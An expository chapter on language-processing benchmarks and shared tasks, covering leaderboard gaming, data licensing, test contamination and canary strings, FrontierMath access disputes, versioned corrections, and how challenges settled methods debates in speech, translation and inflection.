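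Whether such a gain is unfair depends on what the company releases. If it releases the version that voters preferred, its users get that version too, and LMArena reasonably calls this a good use of a benchmark. But Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to appeal to voters, not the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

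Testing more private versions also gives a company more of the site's questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can gain a lot on a test by practicing on similar questions, and Singh and colleagues found only limited improvement on other tasks.

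### Rules for organisers

A submission limit reduces what entrants can learn from the leaderboard. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 coin-toss sheets would gain an entrant only about two points, compared with seven for 1,000 sheets. The limit has to apply to people, not just accounts, because an entrant could otherwise open 1,000 accounts and submit one sheet from each. This would also get around the Ladder, which always shows the score of an account's first submission.

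A final test set that each team uses only once offers better protection, because teams can't adapt to scores they haven't seen. If 1,000 teams each choose one system before the final scores come out, the 2.3-point margin for systems fixed in advance applies again. The winner's score will still tend to be a little too high, because it is the highest of many noisy results. Once the organisers publish the final scores, they need new items for the next round.

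Entrants should also disclose every attempt, so that readers can judge how much of a lead might be luck. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the scores of all private versions permanently and to set a public limit, such as three, on how many a company can test at once. LMArena agreed to a weaker rule. If a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

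Disclosure matters most when organisers can't enforce a limit. The 2016 text normalization data includes the test answers, so entrants can score themselves as often as they like, and the classes of most interest have far fewer than 10,000 items. If an entrant tried 20 systems that each misread 8% of sums of money, with independent errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one read all 36 sums in the English test correctly. The chance for a single system would be about 5%.

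## Release terms: licences, hidden answers and corrections

Entrants can score themselves on the 2016 data because Sproat and Jaitly published the test answers. A challenge's release terms determine whether the answers are public, who can enter, what entrants may do with the data afterwards and how anyone can get a wrong answer fixed.

### Who can get the data

An open licence lets anyone copy and reuse the data, sometimes with conditions. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences, offers several versions. Amazon Science's *Proteno*, a 2021 release of text normalization data, uses two of them. Anyone may use the English and Spanish parts, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The Tamil part is for non-commercial use only.

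Organisers can't license data they don't own. HPLT (2023), which distributes text from the web, waives its rights in the packaging of its data, claims none in the text itself, and tells the text's owners how to ask for its removal. Each removal would change the dataset, so two teams that downloaded it a year apart might not have the same data.

The Linguistic Data Consortium charges for membership instead. Cieri and colleagues count more than 900 corpora in its catalogue, and from 2004 it released about 36 a year. Membership is good value for a large laboratory, but not for a student who needs one test set and whose university isn't a member. The consortium can also act as a neutral party. In DARPA's programmes it often supplied both the training and test data, and its staff had to be careful about using any participant's system to prepare annotations, since this could favour that participant.

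Clinical notes may identify patients even without their names, so hospitals usually release them under a data-use agreement. To get MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, applicants must take a course in research ethics and promise not to share the data or try to identify anyone. The process excludes people who have nobody to vouch for them. The agreement also restricts methods that send the text to an online commercial language model.

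Some licences permit little beyond evaluation. Under the "Benchmark" right in the *Montreal Data License (MDL)*, a user may train models on the data to compare them, but may use the trained models only to show the results. This restriction matters little to a university group, but a company that wants to sell its entry would have to retrain it on other data, so the published score would be for a different system from the one it sells.

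Limits on publicity affect readers more than entrants. NIST's evaluation plans have commonly let participants publish their own scores but not advertise that they won, or compare themselves with other named teams without consent. Companies may be more willing to enter a test if a poor result won't appear in a rival's advertising, but outsiders learn less about who did well. Sponsors can also leave the tester free to publish. When xAI paid the research group Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the results regardless of how the model did, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

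### What became of the 2016 promises

Sproat and Jaitly made several promises about the release before they decided where to put the data. By January 2017, the abstract of their paper included a note that the data were available. The front page of the *text normalization data* repository now directs users to Kaggle for the files.

| Promise | What users find |
|---|---|
| Training, development and test data with answers | On Kaggle, with Polish added by request |
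| The same split for everyone | A script that recreates it |
| Scoring scripts | None mentioned on the repository's front page |
| "Most likely" a Creative Commons 4.0 licence | No licence named on the front page |
| A way to submit corrections | None described on the front page |
| The grammar used in the finite-state filter | Related grammars in a separate repository |

The release therefore kept the two promises that matter most for comparing systems, the data and the split. The missing scoring script is a bigger problem than it may seem, because entrants have to decide for themselves how to treat empty output and which tokens to count.

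The licence promise was vague because "Creative Commons 4.0" is a family of licences, some of which forbid commercial use or sharing adapted versions. Wikipedia's licence also applies to the text in the challenge, although Sproat and Jaitly chose Wikipedia partly because its text was already public and so raised "no licensing issues". That licence requires users to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.

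The separate repository, Google Research's *Text normalization covering grammars*, holds grammars for English and Russian. Its description associates them with two other papers, so they may not be the exact grammar that Sproat and Jaitly promised. Google archived the repository in June 2026, so people can still copy the grammars but can't submit fixes there.

Google also released Kestrel's software, but Zhang and colleagues note that the open version has only sample grammars for part of English. Outsiders therefore can't use the full system to label new text for another test set with the same conventions, and would have to label it by hand.

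### Public, hidden and delayed answers

Public answers let researchers see why a system lost points. Sproat and Jaitly had to read the finite-state filter's Russian output next to the answers to discover that errors in the data accounted for most of its apparent failures. An entrant who received only a score would probably have discarded the filter.

Organisers can instead keep the answers on a server that scores entrants' submissions. This makes it harder to tune a system to individual test items, especially if the number of submissions is limited. Entrants can still study their errors on the development set, though they may miss problems that occur only in the test. The bigger problem is that nobody can score a new system or check an old result once the organisers stop maintaining the server. Organisers can avoid this by leaving the answers with an archive that will publish them if the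 server closes.

Hiding the answers doesn't help much if people can easily work them out. A cheat working as fast as one of the 2016 authors, who labelled tokens by hand, could label the whole English test in about 11 hours. To prevent this, organisers have to hide the questions too and run the systems themselves.

Even then, testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Most of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, is private. For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by another company, Fireworks. Requests there failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from the main set instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

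A delayed release keeps the answers secret only while a contest is running. In *Noisy Sentences Dataset*, Cholakov (2023) withheld the test answers for a set of corrupted sentences in five languages because of a Kaggle competition, and planned to publish them in March 2023. Once the answers are public, researchers can analyse errors and run the test without a server, but it can no longer serve as a secret test.

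For some tasks, the organisers don't need an answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. No solutions existed to leak when the benchmark came out, although later models could learn from any that people publish. This wouldn't work for text normalization, because a program can't verify a reading without the correct one to compare it with.

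### How researchers measure contamination

Secrecy matters more for language models because their developers train them on vast amounts of web text. Contamination occurs when that text includes test items or their answers, and it can happen unintentionally.

If the training data is available, the simplest check is to look for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This catches copies but not rewordings. "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall and weighs 150lb" and "A newborn giraffe weighs 150lb and stands 6ft tall" don't share three words in a row, yet a model could learn the same height and weight from either.

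In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1% of the text from its main training and all of the data from the later stages. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looked for close matches, and used a language model to judge whether the closest ones were equivalent to the test items. They found that 77.5% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and all of the beginners' Python exercises in MBPP had at least one equivalent in the training data.

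Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logical reasoning test that Olmo's developers used to evaluate the model. The copies were in the data for the last stage of training, during which Olmo's score on the test rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The researchers think the copies probably caused the rise, but the model was also learning from other material during that stage.

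They measured the effect more directly by training Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of each of three tests, including MuSR, in which a model has to solve murder mysteries.

| Test | Accuracy before | On the half it trained on | On the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it hadn't seen as on those it had, and training on reworded copies worked about as well as training on exact ones. It didn't improve on a different set of detective puzzles, so it seems to have learned how to do this test rather than how to solve such puzzles in general. The training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, which may account for some of the gain. On ZebraLogic, rewording removed nearly all of the benefit and sometimes lowered the score.

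In another experiment the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded mysteries from half of MuSR, an amount of contamination they considered realistic. The resulting model scored 66.4% on that half and 54.4% on the other, while a model trained only on ordinary examples scored 50.0% on the whole test. (Olmo's score before training was lower in this experiment, at 42.8%.) But the researchers had based the amount on MBPP, whose simple exercises recur all over the web. They found no copies or rewordings of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment may exaggerate what happens to tests like MuSR.

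Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can compare its score on the published test with its score on altered or newly written items of similar difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues tested this idea on small models they had trained from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, 2026). Accuracy changed little with up to ten copies, rose steeply at around 100, and reached the highest possible score with the most copies.

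When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared. Their largest model got no more than 0.04% right in either case, however many copies of the original problems it had seen. It failed on the reworded problems even though it had memorized their answers. Its failure on the problems with changed numbers is less informative, since models this small couldn't solve such problems even without contamination.

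Altered items are therefore good at exposing a model that has memorized the wording. They may miss one that has learned from reworded copies, as Olmo did with MuSR, because such a model could do equally well on another rewording. New items partly avoid this problem if their writers don't follow the old templates, but they may be harder or easier than the originals.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs no new items. It adds a few examples from a dataset to the model's prompt. This usually makes a model more confident about a dataset it hasn't seen, but can make it less confident about one it has memorized, because the examples disrupt its recall.

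### Markers, encryption and bans on training

Organisers can try to keep a test out of training data by adding a unique run of characters, often called a canary string, to every file. The string is very unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance, so developers can search for it and drop any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data must have included a document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tasks, popularised the idea in 2022.

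Developers don't reliably act on these markers. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced BIG-bench's marker: GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by marker and looks for the text of benchmark questions instead. The post describes Anthropic's case as more puzzling because the company's public statements often imply that it filters by marker.

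A model that can reproduce the marker hasn't necessarily been trained on the test, since people also quote the marker when discussing the test. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that Google's method is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the marker. According to the post, that method misses documents that discuss a benchmark without quoting its questions. It also can't work for a benchmark the developer doesn't know about. The commenter would have preferred to use both methods, which seems sensible because searching for a fixed string takes very little computation.

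Organisers should also decide in advance what counts as a match. The first version of *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, had a marker but no rule for detecting it. A later version checks first for an exact match to the 28-character marker, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces, and then for near matches. Similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. A copy with one wrong character therefore scores 1 − 1/28, or about 96%.

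The benchmark's public and private files contain the same marker. If a model reproduces it although its developers never had access to the public files, the organisers take this as a sign that the private files have leaked. But if a model was trained on the web, it would be hard to show that its training data didn't include the public marker. Using different markers for the public and private files would give clearer evidence of a leak.

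*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers work only if developers know about them and choose to respond, so they cannot stop a developer who wants to train on the test. A licence that bans such training cannot stop that developer either, but it gives the organisers grounds for complaint. Encryption protects against the test entering training data by accident. If organisers publish the test as an encrypted file with the password beside it, people can open it, but a program that collects web pages will normally store only unreadable data. This protection lasts until somebody posts the decrypted file.

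It is too late to apply any of these measures to the 2016 challenge. Its test answers have been public since 2017, so an entrant using a language model trained on the web would have difficulty showing that the answers weren't in its training data.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath was meant to avoid such doubts by keeping its problems private, but OpenAI had most of them. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI's involvement became public in December, when it announced its o3 model and a record score on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites an account that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch would use them.

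According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, and said that the contract hadn't prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

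*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes an earlier reply in which Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company wouldn't train on the problems. OpenAI has denied using them to guide o3's development, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But a company could benefit from the problems without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model, as entrants do with a development set. Its competitors could not do the same. OpenAI also ran the o3 tests itself, on an earlier set of 180 problems, without Epoch's involvement.

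The holdout set makes it possible to check whether access helped OpenAI's models. If it did, they should do worse on the 50 holdout problems than on the other 250, and the gap should be larger than it is for rival models. But 50 problems are enough to detect only a large effect. For a model that solves about half of each set, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/250), or 7.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

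*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's description of the revised benchmark of June 2026, notes that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch now states this beside the scores, so readers can take it into account.

### Corrections and versions

Correcting a test changes what its scores mean. Suppose two of 100 reference answers are wrong and the baseline, which scored 88, happens to match both. Once the organisers fix them, the baseline's score drops to 86. A new system that scores 87 on the corrected test has beaten the baseline, but anyone who looked up the old figure would think it had lost.

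The FrontierMath revision shows how large the effect can be. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. If no model could have got credit for any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old version was 58%. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). All the models scored higher than before, but their ranking stayed similar. Comparing new scores with old ones would therefore overstate progress in mathematics, because part of the increase came from the corrections.

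Version numbers prevent this mistake if people report them. The version number should also change when the testing conditions do. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with per problem because more models were running out, and called the result version 1.1.0. It reran only some recent, strong models, so the other models' scores still reflected the old limit.

Organisers can often update old scores. If only the reference answer or the scoring script was wrong, they can rescore the output they have kept. If the question was wrong, they have to run the systems again, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Epoch had one case of each in January 2026, both in the hardest part of its benchmark. For the first, it regraded stored solutions and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had been right. For the second, it reran every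 model that had scored above 10% on that part, and two solved the corrected problem. That part had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

Scoring scripts need version numbers too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. They helped its developers fix the fault in version 3.0 of the task, and warned that papers using earlier versions may have reported wrong scores. Organisers can catch such errors before release by submitting the reference answers as an entry and checking that they score 100%.

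The most obvious candidates for correction in the 2016 data are the Russian years that Kestrel read as cardinal numbers. Fixing them in the test files alone would lower the score of every network that had learned the old readings from the training files, including the baseline. The organisers would have to correct both sets of files, retrain the baseline and publish the result as a new version, while keeping the old files available so that others can check earlier scores.

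## What challenges have settled in language processing

Shared tests helped settle three disputes about methods in language processing. Statistical models displaced hand-built knowledge in speech recognition, and neural networks overtook earlier methods in machine translation and word inflection. Later work limited the scope of these conclusions but didn't reverse them. In a fourth dispute, over how people form the English past tense, the two sides tested their models on the same verbs and still disagreed.

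### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group chaired by Allen Newell advised speech researchers to draw on many more kinds of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound to meaning. Hearsay, built at Carnegie Mellon University with DARPA money, combined semi-independent modules, each specialised in one area, to reach an answer. Dragon and Harpy, from the same university, used a single statistical model for every level. Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, looks back on the two approaches in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*.

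The statistical model was a hidden Markov model. It treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a series of unobserved states, producing a short slice of sound at each step. The probability of each sound depends on the state. A model of one vowel might have three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. Training estimates the probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, without anyone marking where each sound starts. To recognise speech, the program searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording.

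Linguists objected that no natural language follows rules as simple as a Markov process, and AI experts doubted that such a model could represent grammar or meaning. Reddy answers that the model is only an approximation, not a claim about language itself. If some fact about the earlier words matters, the designer can add a state to represent it.

Statistical methods prevailed in speech recognition soon after DARPA returned to the field. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the 1990s, researchers had shown by 1986 that hidden Markov models did better than other approaches. Only a handful of organisations had worked with these models until then, but dozens of laboratories soon did. DARPA's programme did not yet have its first large test corpus when researchers made that comparison, so the official tests probably did more to spread the result than to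 produce it.

For the corpus, Resource Management, speakers read aloud sentences such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea", which used a 1,000-word naval vocabulary. After each official test, teams quickly adopted one another's successful algorithms. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the lowest error rates on this corpus and several others. The table combines some of them with broadcast news results from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

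| Test | Material | Earlier word error rate | Later word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read naval queries | about 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | about 67% (1994) | about 40% (1996) |
| Broadcast News | News broadcasts | 16.2% (1997) | 13.5% (1998) |

The error rates don't fall steadily across datasets because researchers moved to harder material as their systems improved. People still made far fewer errors than the systems. One listener missed 0.1% of the words in Resource Management, and transcribers got about 4% wrong in Switchboard.

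Lippmann also warned that recognisers tuned for one corpus generally did worse on others. In one experiment, people held telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read aloud, so a good score on read speech was a poor guide to performance on conversation. The problem persisted in 2021, when Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues noted in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggle to generalise to other uses.

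From about 2010, deep neural networks began to replace the winning models. At first, they matched sounds to states inside recognisers that kept the Markov states. Developers still estimate a recogniser's parameters from recordings, but this approach did not completely replace hand-made knowledge in the 1990s, when systems still relied on dictionaries with a phonetic spelling for every word.

### Machine translation

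The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs a yearly shared task in which systems translate recent text and people judge the results. Until the mid-2010s, most of the strongest entries were phrase-based. Phrase-based systems learn translations of short word sequences from texts that exist in two languages, then combine them using a model of fluent output. Supporters of neural translation claimed that one network could learn the whole process, taking in a sentence and producing its translation word by word.

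In 2015 a neural system from Montreal was among the best at translating English into German, but phrase-based and related systems still led in most other directions. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* that a year later their neural entries were best or tied for best in seven of the eight directions they entered. That ranking covers constrained systems, which may learn only from data that the organisers allow.

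The restriction makes the result more informative, because the neural systems could not have won by using private data. But the Edinburgh team used the permitted data in a new way, by machine-translating ordinary text in the target language back into the source language and training on the resulting pairs. Phrase-based systems already used such text to score fluency, but earlier neural systems had mostly not used it. The 2016 result therefore supports neural networks combined with this technique.

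Later work tested how much training data neural translation needs to beat phrase-based translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on different amounts of English–Spanish text. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that earlier comparisons had used networks set up for large datasets. After adjusting the network's size and training for small datasets, they beat a phrase-based system with far less data than people had thought necessary.

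By 2025 the competition was mostly between different kinds of neural systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 language models and online translation services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was among the best in most of the language pairs that people judged. The organisers had chosen harder texts because strong systems had become difficult to tell apart on easy ones.

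This is a useful ranking but a weaker test of methods than the one in 2016. Companies don't disclose everything that went into their general-purpose models, so a win could come from the design, the training text or the amount of computing. A specialised translation model might do as well with the same resources.

### Word inflection

Inflection is the change in a word's form that marks features such as tense and number, as when "run" becomes "running". SIGMORPHON, a research group for the computational study of word forms and sounds, made inflection a shared task in 2016. Systems received a word and a description of the form to produce. In harder versions, they started from an inflected form, such as "ran", sometimes without being told which form it was.

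Older systems for inflection learned rules for editing a word's letters. The rival claim was that a neural network could learn to write the inflected form letter by letter. According to *Morphological Processing of Low-Resource Languages* (2022), the first neural model for inflection failed to beat earlier approaches on some datasets.

*The SIGMORPHON 2016 Shared Task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2016) compared entries from nine teams in ten languages, with an average of more than 10,000 training examples per task in each language. Across all tasks and languages, the best neural system beat the best non-neural one by 13.76 percentage points. On the simplest task, the winner averaged 95.56%. In Maltese, which changes the inside of words as well as their endings, the best system scored 88.99% and the organisers' edit-based baseline scored 38.49%.

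The network described by Kann and Schütze (2016) in *Single-Model Encoder-Decoder with Explicit Morphological Representation for Reinflection* came first in all ten languages. It took the labels for the target form as input symbols alongside the word's letters, so one network could learn every kind of change in a language, and examples of one kind helped it with others.

That settled the matter for languages with thousands of examples, but many languages have far fewer. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2017), in *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task*, extended the test to 52 languages and three sizes of training set. The table gives the average accuracy of four neural entries and the organisers' baseline, which learns simple rules.

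| System | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-learning baseline | 77.8% | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| University of Zurich | 95.1% | 82.8% | 50.6% |
| LMU Munich | 94.7% | 82.6% | 46.6% |
| University of Florida | 87.3% | 68.8% | 27.5% |
| National Institute of Informatics and University of Tokyo | 91.5% | 65.1% | 1.3% |

The baseline compares pairs of forms and extracts changes to their beginnings and endings. From the German *schielen* ("to squint") and its participle *geschielt*, it learns to replace *-en* with *-t* and add *ge-*. It can then turn *kaufen* ("to buy") into *gekauft*. The baseline does so well with little data because it can learn such a change from one example. The Tokyo network beat it by almost 14 points with 10,000 examples but performed very poorly with 100.

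The networks that did well with 100 training examples had a built-in preference for copying letters or extra training data. The Zurich system, a neural version of older letter-editing methods, had the built-in preference. One of the teams that made extra data taught its network to copy random strings of letters, which worked almost as well as copying real words. Cotterell and colleagues thought that such differences in training data probably mattered more than differences in network design.

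The 2017 round was a poor test of non-neural systems, however. Only one team entered a system with no neural component, and it did badly. The neural networks were mainly compared with a baseline that the organisers had designed partly for speed, so the scores can't show how well a stronger non-neural system would have done.

In the low-data setting of *The CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2018), the best systems beat the previous year's results in 41 of the 52 languages used in both years. In a new task, systems had to use the rest of the sentence to choose the right form of a word. Few entries consistently beat both a simple neural network and a program that repeated the dictionary form.

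The 2020 round covered 90 languages. All four winners were neural, but non-neural learners and hand-written grammars matched or beat the networks in some languages, including Ingrian, Tajik and Tagalog, especially where there was very little data (*SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*, 2020). So the 2016 conclusion holds for the amounts of data tested that year. With much less data, the best method depends on the language and the knowledge its designers build in.

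### The English past tense

A much older dispute concerned how people learn inflection. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network, also called a connectionist model, to turn English verbs into their past tense. It learned regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular ones such as "sing" in the same way, and they suggested that children might do so too, without learning an explicit rule.

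Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people have a rule, "add *-ed*", and memorise the exceptions. They pointed out that the network produced forms no child would, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". They also argued that its apparently childlike stages of learning came from a sudden change in the verbs its designers had given it.

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, built a network that avoided many of these faults. They argued that flaws in one program don't refute the idea behind it. They wanted critics to build a working symbolic model, one that uses explicit rules, so that researchers could compare competing implementations. Much like Sproat and Jaitly's challenge, theirs asked for a better system instead of more argument.

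Ling (1994) addressed the challenge in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*. His program learned decision trees, which choose each sound of the past tense through a series of yes-or-no questions about the verb. In direct comparisons, it did much better than neural networks on verbs not used in training.

The dispute continued because the two sides disagreed about how people form the past tense, which the score didn't measure. A program can get more verbs right than its rival while working less like a person. Ling's result also only partly supported Pinker and Prince. It showed that a symbolic program could learn the task well, but his decision trees did not use the single rule with memorised exceptions that the two had proposed.

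More accurate networks didn't end the argument either. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Cognitive Science*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) found that the kind of network that had won at SIGMORPHON overcame many of the old objections, and reported that it handled invented verbs in a humanlike way. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) found that how well the network matched people's answers on invented verbs varied from one training run to the next. Even when they combined the runs, it matched people less well than an older rule-based model did.

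Comparing models' answers with people's is closer to the original question than counting correct verbs. A challenge that might settle that question would need new answers from people on invented verbs, records of the mistakes children make at different ages, and training data similar to what children hear. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on how closely a model must match the human data. Otherwise the losing side could reasonably say, as MacWhinney and Leinbach did, that only one implementation had failed.

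### Better methods, more data or faster computers

Scores can rise because researchers find better methods or because they have more data and faster computers. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that word error rates in DARPA's programme fell by a factor of five in five years, and attributes the fall to shared corpora, better models of sounds and of word sequences, and faster experiments. Faster search algorithms and computers let researchers run a large experiment overnight and try a change the next day.

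A rough calculation makes it unlikely that more recordings were the main reason the error rate on Resource Management fell from 20% to 3.6%. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* gives a rule for this corpus: the error rate falls with the square root of the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves it. Achieving the whole reduction through data alone would have taken about 31 times as much. The final training set had only about four hours of speech, so researchers would have had to start with about eight minutes.

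Improved models could account for the drop. Using a different model of each sound depending on the sounds before and after it roughly halved the error rate, and so did adding information about how the sound was changing. Accounting for how words run together and estimating probabilities better each reduced errors by about 20%. If these gains were independent, together they would cut the error rate to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 of its original value, about a sixfold reduction. The gains probably overlapped, and researchers needed fast computers to find them, so this calculation shows only that better models were a sufficient explanation.

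Data mattered more in later systems. Reddy says the most important force behind progress in speech recognition was the statistical framework, supported by computing power and massive training data. He adds that companies gained their competitive edge mostly from the huge amounts of data they could collect online.

A cleaner way to separate these causes is to run the old and new methods on both the old and new data, with the same computing budget. Suppose the old method has an error rate of 20% on the old data and 14% on the new, while the new method has 12% and 5%. The new method then lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points on the old data and 9 on the new, and the extra data lowers it by 6 points for the old method and 7 for the new. Koehn and Knowles did something similar in their translation experiment by varying the data for both kinds of system.

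Such experiments still don't isolate the effect of holding a challenge, since researchers might have found the same methods without one. IBM and Carnegie Mellon were already using hidden Markov models for speech in the 1970s, and a workshop in 1980 brought in AT&T and the research company BBN. DARPA's tests may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

The improvement at SIGMORPHON between 2017 and 2018 is better evidence that the challenge itself helped. The low-data condition stayed the same, one year was too short for computing to change much, and nearly all the new entries built on highly ranked systems from the year before. Some of the gain may be luck, because the best score tends to rise with the number of entries, but that number rose only from 24 to 27.

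To measure the effect of a contest properly, organisers could prepare data for 60 languages, choose 30 at random for a shared task, and release the other 30 datasets at the same time without one. If accuracy rose faster in the contest languages, the contest would be the likely reason. Methods developed for one group would soon spread to the other, though, so the comparison would probably underestimate the benefit.

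### What shared tasks give a field

Shared tasks make research cheaper by spreading the cost of data. The Linguistic Data Consortium has raised its standard membership fee only once, and Cieri and colleagues calculate that by 2021 the fee had fallen to 63% of its 1992 level after inflation. By then the consortium had also doubled its yearly output of corpora from an average of 18 in its first eight years.

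Challenges also spread methods quickly. In the inflection tasks, about a third of the systems were neural in 2016, and a year later all but one team used neural networks. The Zurich system that won in 2017 extended the previous year's runner-up, and the organisers based their new baseline on a 2016 entry from the University of Colorado.

The same figures could also illustrate the main criticism of benchmarking, that it has narrowed artificial intelligence research. Koch and Peterson make this argument in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), using interviews and computational analysis to trace the change to the American government's intervention in the late 1980s. They grant that benchmarks gave researchers clear signs of progress and helped the field absorb new talent quickly. But they argue that benchmarks also reward small, safe gains in accuracy, so researchers had little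 reason to explore alternatives to ever-larger neural networks, or to work on problems such as explaining a model's decisions and reducing its energy use.

Switching to neural networks for inflection was reasonable where training data was plentiful, since they had won by almost 14 points. The case for switching was much weaker with 100 training examples, but by 2017 hardly anyone was entering any other kind of system. If a field drops a method everywhere because it lost under one set of conditions, later challenges will have no strong version of it to test.

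Some of the criticism comes from people who helped establish the practice. Church and Hestness complain that the research literature "is turning into a giant leaderboard", in which papers need good numbers but little insight. They also describe a large gap, first noticed by their colleague Jack Godfrey, between systems' performance on academic tests and on the tasks that sponsors care about.

Critics of the standard score for part-of-speech tagging think it has held back progress for decades, because it counts a defensible tag that differs from the reference answer the same as a mistake no person would make. People could review the cases where a system and the reference differ, but raising money for this has been hard because the commercial value is small.

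Even so, Church and Hestness prefer evaluation to what came before it. In their account, reviewers used to favour papers from their own school of thought, and debates depended on personalities. Researchers would tell funders that they had solved the problems in their last proposal, then propose something more ambitious. Before Church presented a part-of-speech tagger in 1988, colleagues told him that this problem and every other problem in syntax had already been solved. The audience was pleased to see a program that actually worked and could stand up to a test. This history is a strong argument against returning to unmeasured claims, but it doesn't show that the field needs to give scores as much weight as it now does.

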